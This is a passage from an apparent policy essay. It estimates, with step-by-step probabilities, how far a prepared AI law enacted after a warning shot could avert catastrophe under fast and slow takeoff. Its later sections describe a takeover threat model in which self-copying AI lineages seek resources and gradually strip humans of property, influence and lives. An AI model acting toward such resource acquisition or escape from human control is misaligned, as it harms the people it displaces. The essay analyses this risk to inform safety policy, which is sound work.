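| The plan is law in time | 16% | 45% |
| The plan tips the outcome | 3% | 12% |
| **Chance of tipping the outcome** | **0.06%** | **2.2%** |

**Occurrence.** If each generation has a 10% chance of producing a revealing event, the chance of at least one is 27% over three generations, 41% over five (close to the starting figure), and 57% over eight. The slow version uses 50% rather than 57% because later models may be better at avoiding exposure, as Carlsmith feared.

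**Plan.** The figure for a fast takeoff falls to 50% because an 18-month timetable is useless when only six months remain. Advocates would have to rewrite the law during the emergency, possibly for systems trained in unfamiliar ways. A slow takeoff gives drafters more time to find faults and governments more time to build the means of enforcement, but the figure rises only to 80% because a plan can go out of date in five years if nobody revises it.

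**Influence.** The starting estimate is 39%. The fast version assumes that only 40% of the laws behind that estimate would be in force within six months, which lowers it to 16%. Congress passed the 1962 drug law that quickly, but Kefauver already had a bill. The slow version allows time for another Congress and a new president, but it adds only six percentage points. As Larsen points out, extra years don't ensure that people will recognize the danger, and AI companies might use those years to become richer and more influential.

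In the fast version, officials could use the law's emergency powers but would have few of its inspectors or standards, so the chance of success falls from 8% to 3%. In the slow version, the full law would cover several generations of models, and researchers could study each generation's failures before companies built the next, so the chance rises to 12%. That figure assumes that the law prevents doom in 15% of cases and that the world flourishes in 80% of those cases.

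Each of the four probabilities differs by at most a factor of four between the two versions, but their products differ by a factor of 33. If the two versions are equally likely, the correct average is about 1.1%, whereas averaging each step first and then multiplying gives about 0.6%.

Companies matter relatively more when time is short, because they can stop a training run without waiting for Congress. Suppose that when the planned law is not in force, there is a 1% chance that companies or governments, acting on their own after a warning shot, save a doomed world. Adding this route raises the slow-takeoff estimate from 2.2% to 2.5% and the fast-takeoff estimate from 0.06% to 0.31%, where it accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Someone who expects a fast takeoff therefore has good reason to work on companies' emergency procedures, even if a law would achieve more in a slow takeoff.

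### Whether slower is always better

The slow-takeoff version of the argument depends on people using the extra time well. But the public could get used to minor incidents and be calmer after five years of them than after one severe incident next spring.

A slower takeoff also gives dangerous technology more time to spread, which could make an effective halt less likely even though diplomats have longer to negotiate one. Suppose a halt works only if every developer of dangerous AI obeys it, and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so. The chance that they all comply is 86% with three developers but only 36% with 20.

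How much a slowdown helps depends on when it happens. Christiano told Patel that if companies built very powerful AI and then delayed deploying it for safety reasons, somebody might steal the system or the methods behind it. He therefore wants the pause to come before a dangerous system exists, when the extra time can go into security and alignment without the risk of also giving thieves longer to act.

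However, a pause that began before most people saw the danger might lose political support and collapse before anyone had used it to solve alignment. In the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, one speaker said, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

The most far-reaching objection is that a smooth takeoff could go well at first and still end badly. Suppose AI systems are fairly friendly, researchers learn from many experiments, and defences stop every early takeover attempt. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority controls the world. AI systems can copy and modify themselves, and a few lineages start to acquire as many resources as possible. These lineages grow faster than the others and pass the tendency on to their successors.

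This need not cause conflict while unused resources are plentiful. Once those run out, the systems that care about people have to compete with systems that devote no resources to them. Humans think and act far more slowly than either, so they might lose their property, their influence and eventually their lives over some 10 to 80 years. The argument draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who considers the present unusual because wealth has grown faster than population. For most of history, population grew until people had little to spare, and digital minds that copy themselves could bring that back.

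Friendly AI systems might foresee this and agree on lasting limits. But they would have to do so while they were still dominant, and a body strong enough to enforce those limits forever could become a tyranny. One reply is that nobody watching the first steam engines in 1712 could have planned for all their consequences, and that trying to control a future we can't yet see may make things worse. That is a fair reason to distrust detailed plans for the next century, but it is less reassuring about a danger that grows through competition, because later generations of people may no longer have enough power to correct the mistake.

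The argument requires several assumptions to hold for decades, including that nobody creates an authority able to restrain the expansion. But it shows why surviving the first few years is not enough for a flourishing future. It also describes a disaster with no obvious moment for a warning shot, since each loss of human influence might look like an ordinary business decision. In the slow version, if only half of the rescued worlds flourished instead of the assumed 80%, the final step would fall from 12% to 7.5% and the total from 2.2% to about 1.4%.
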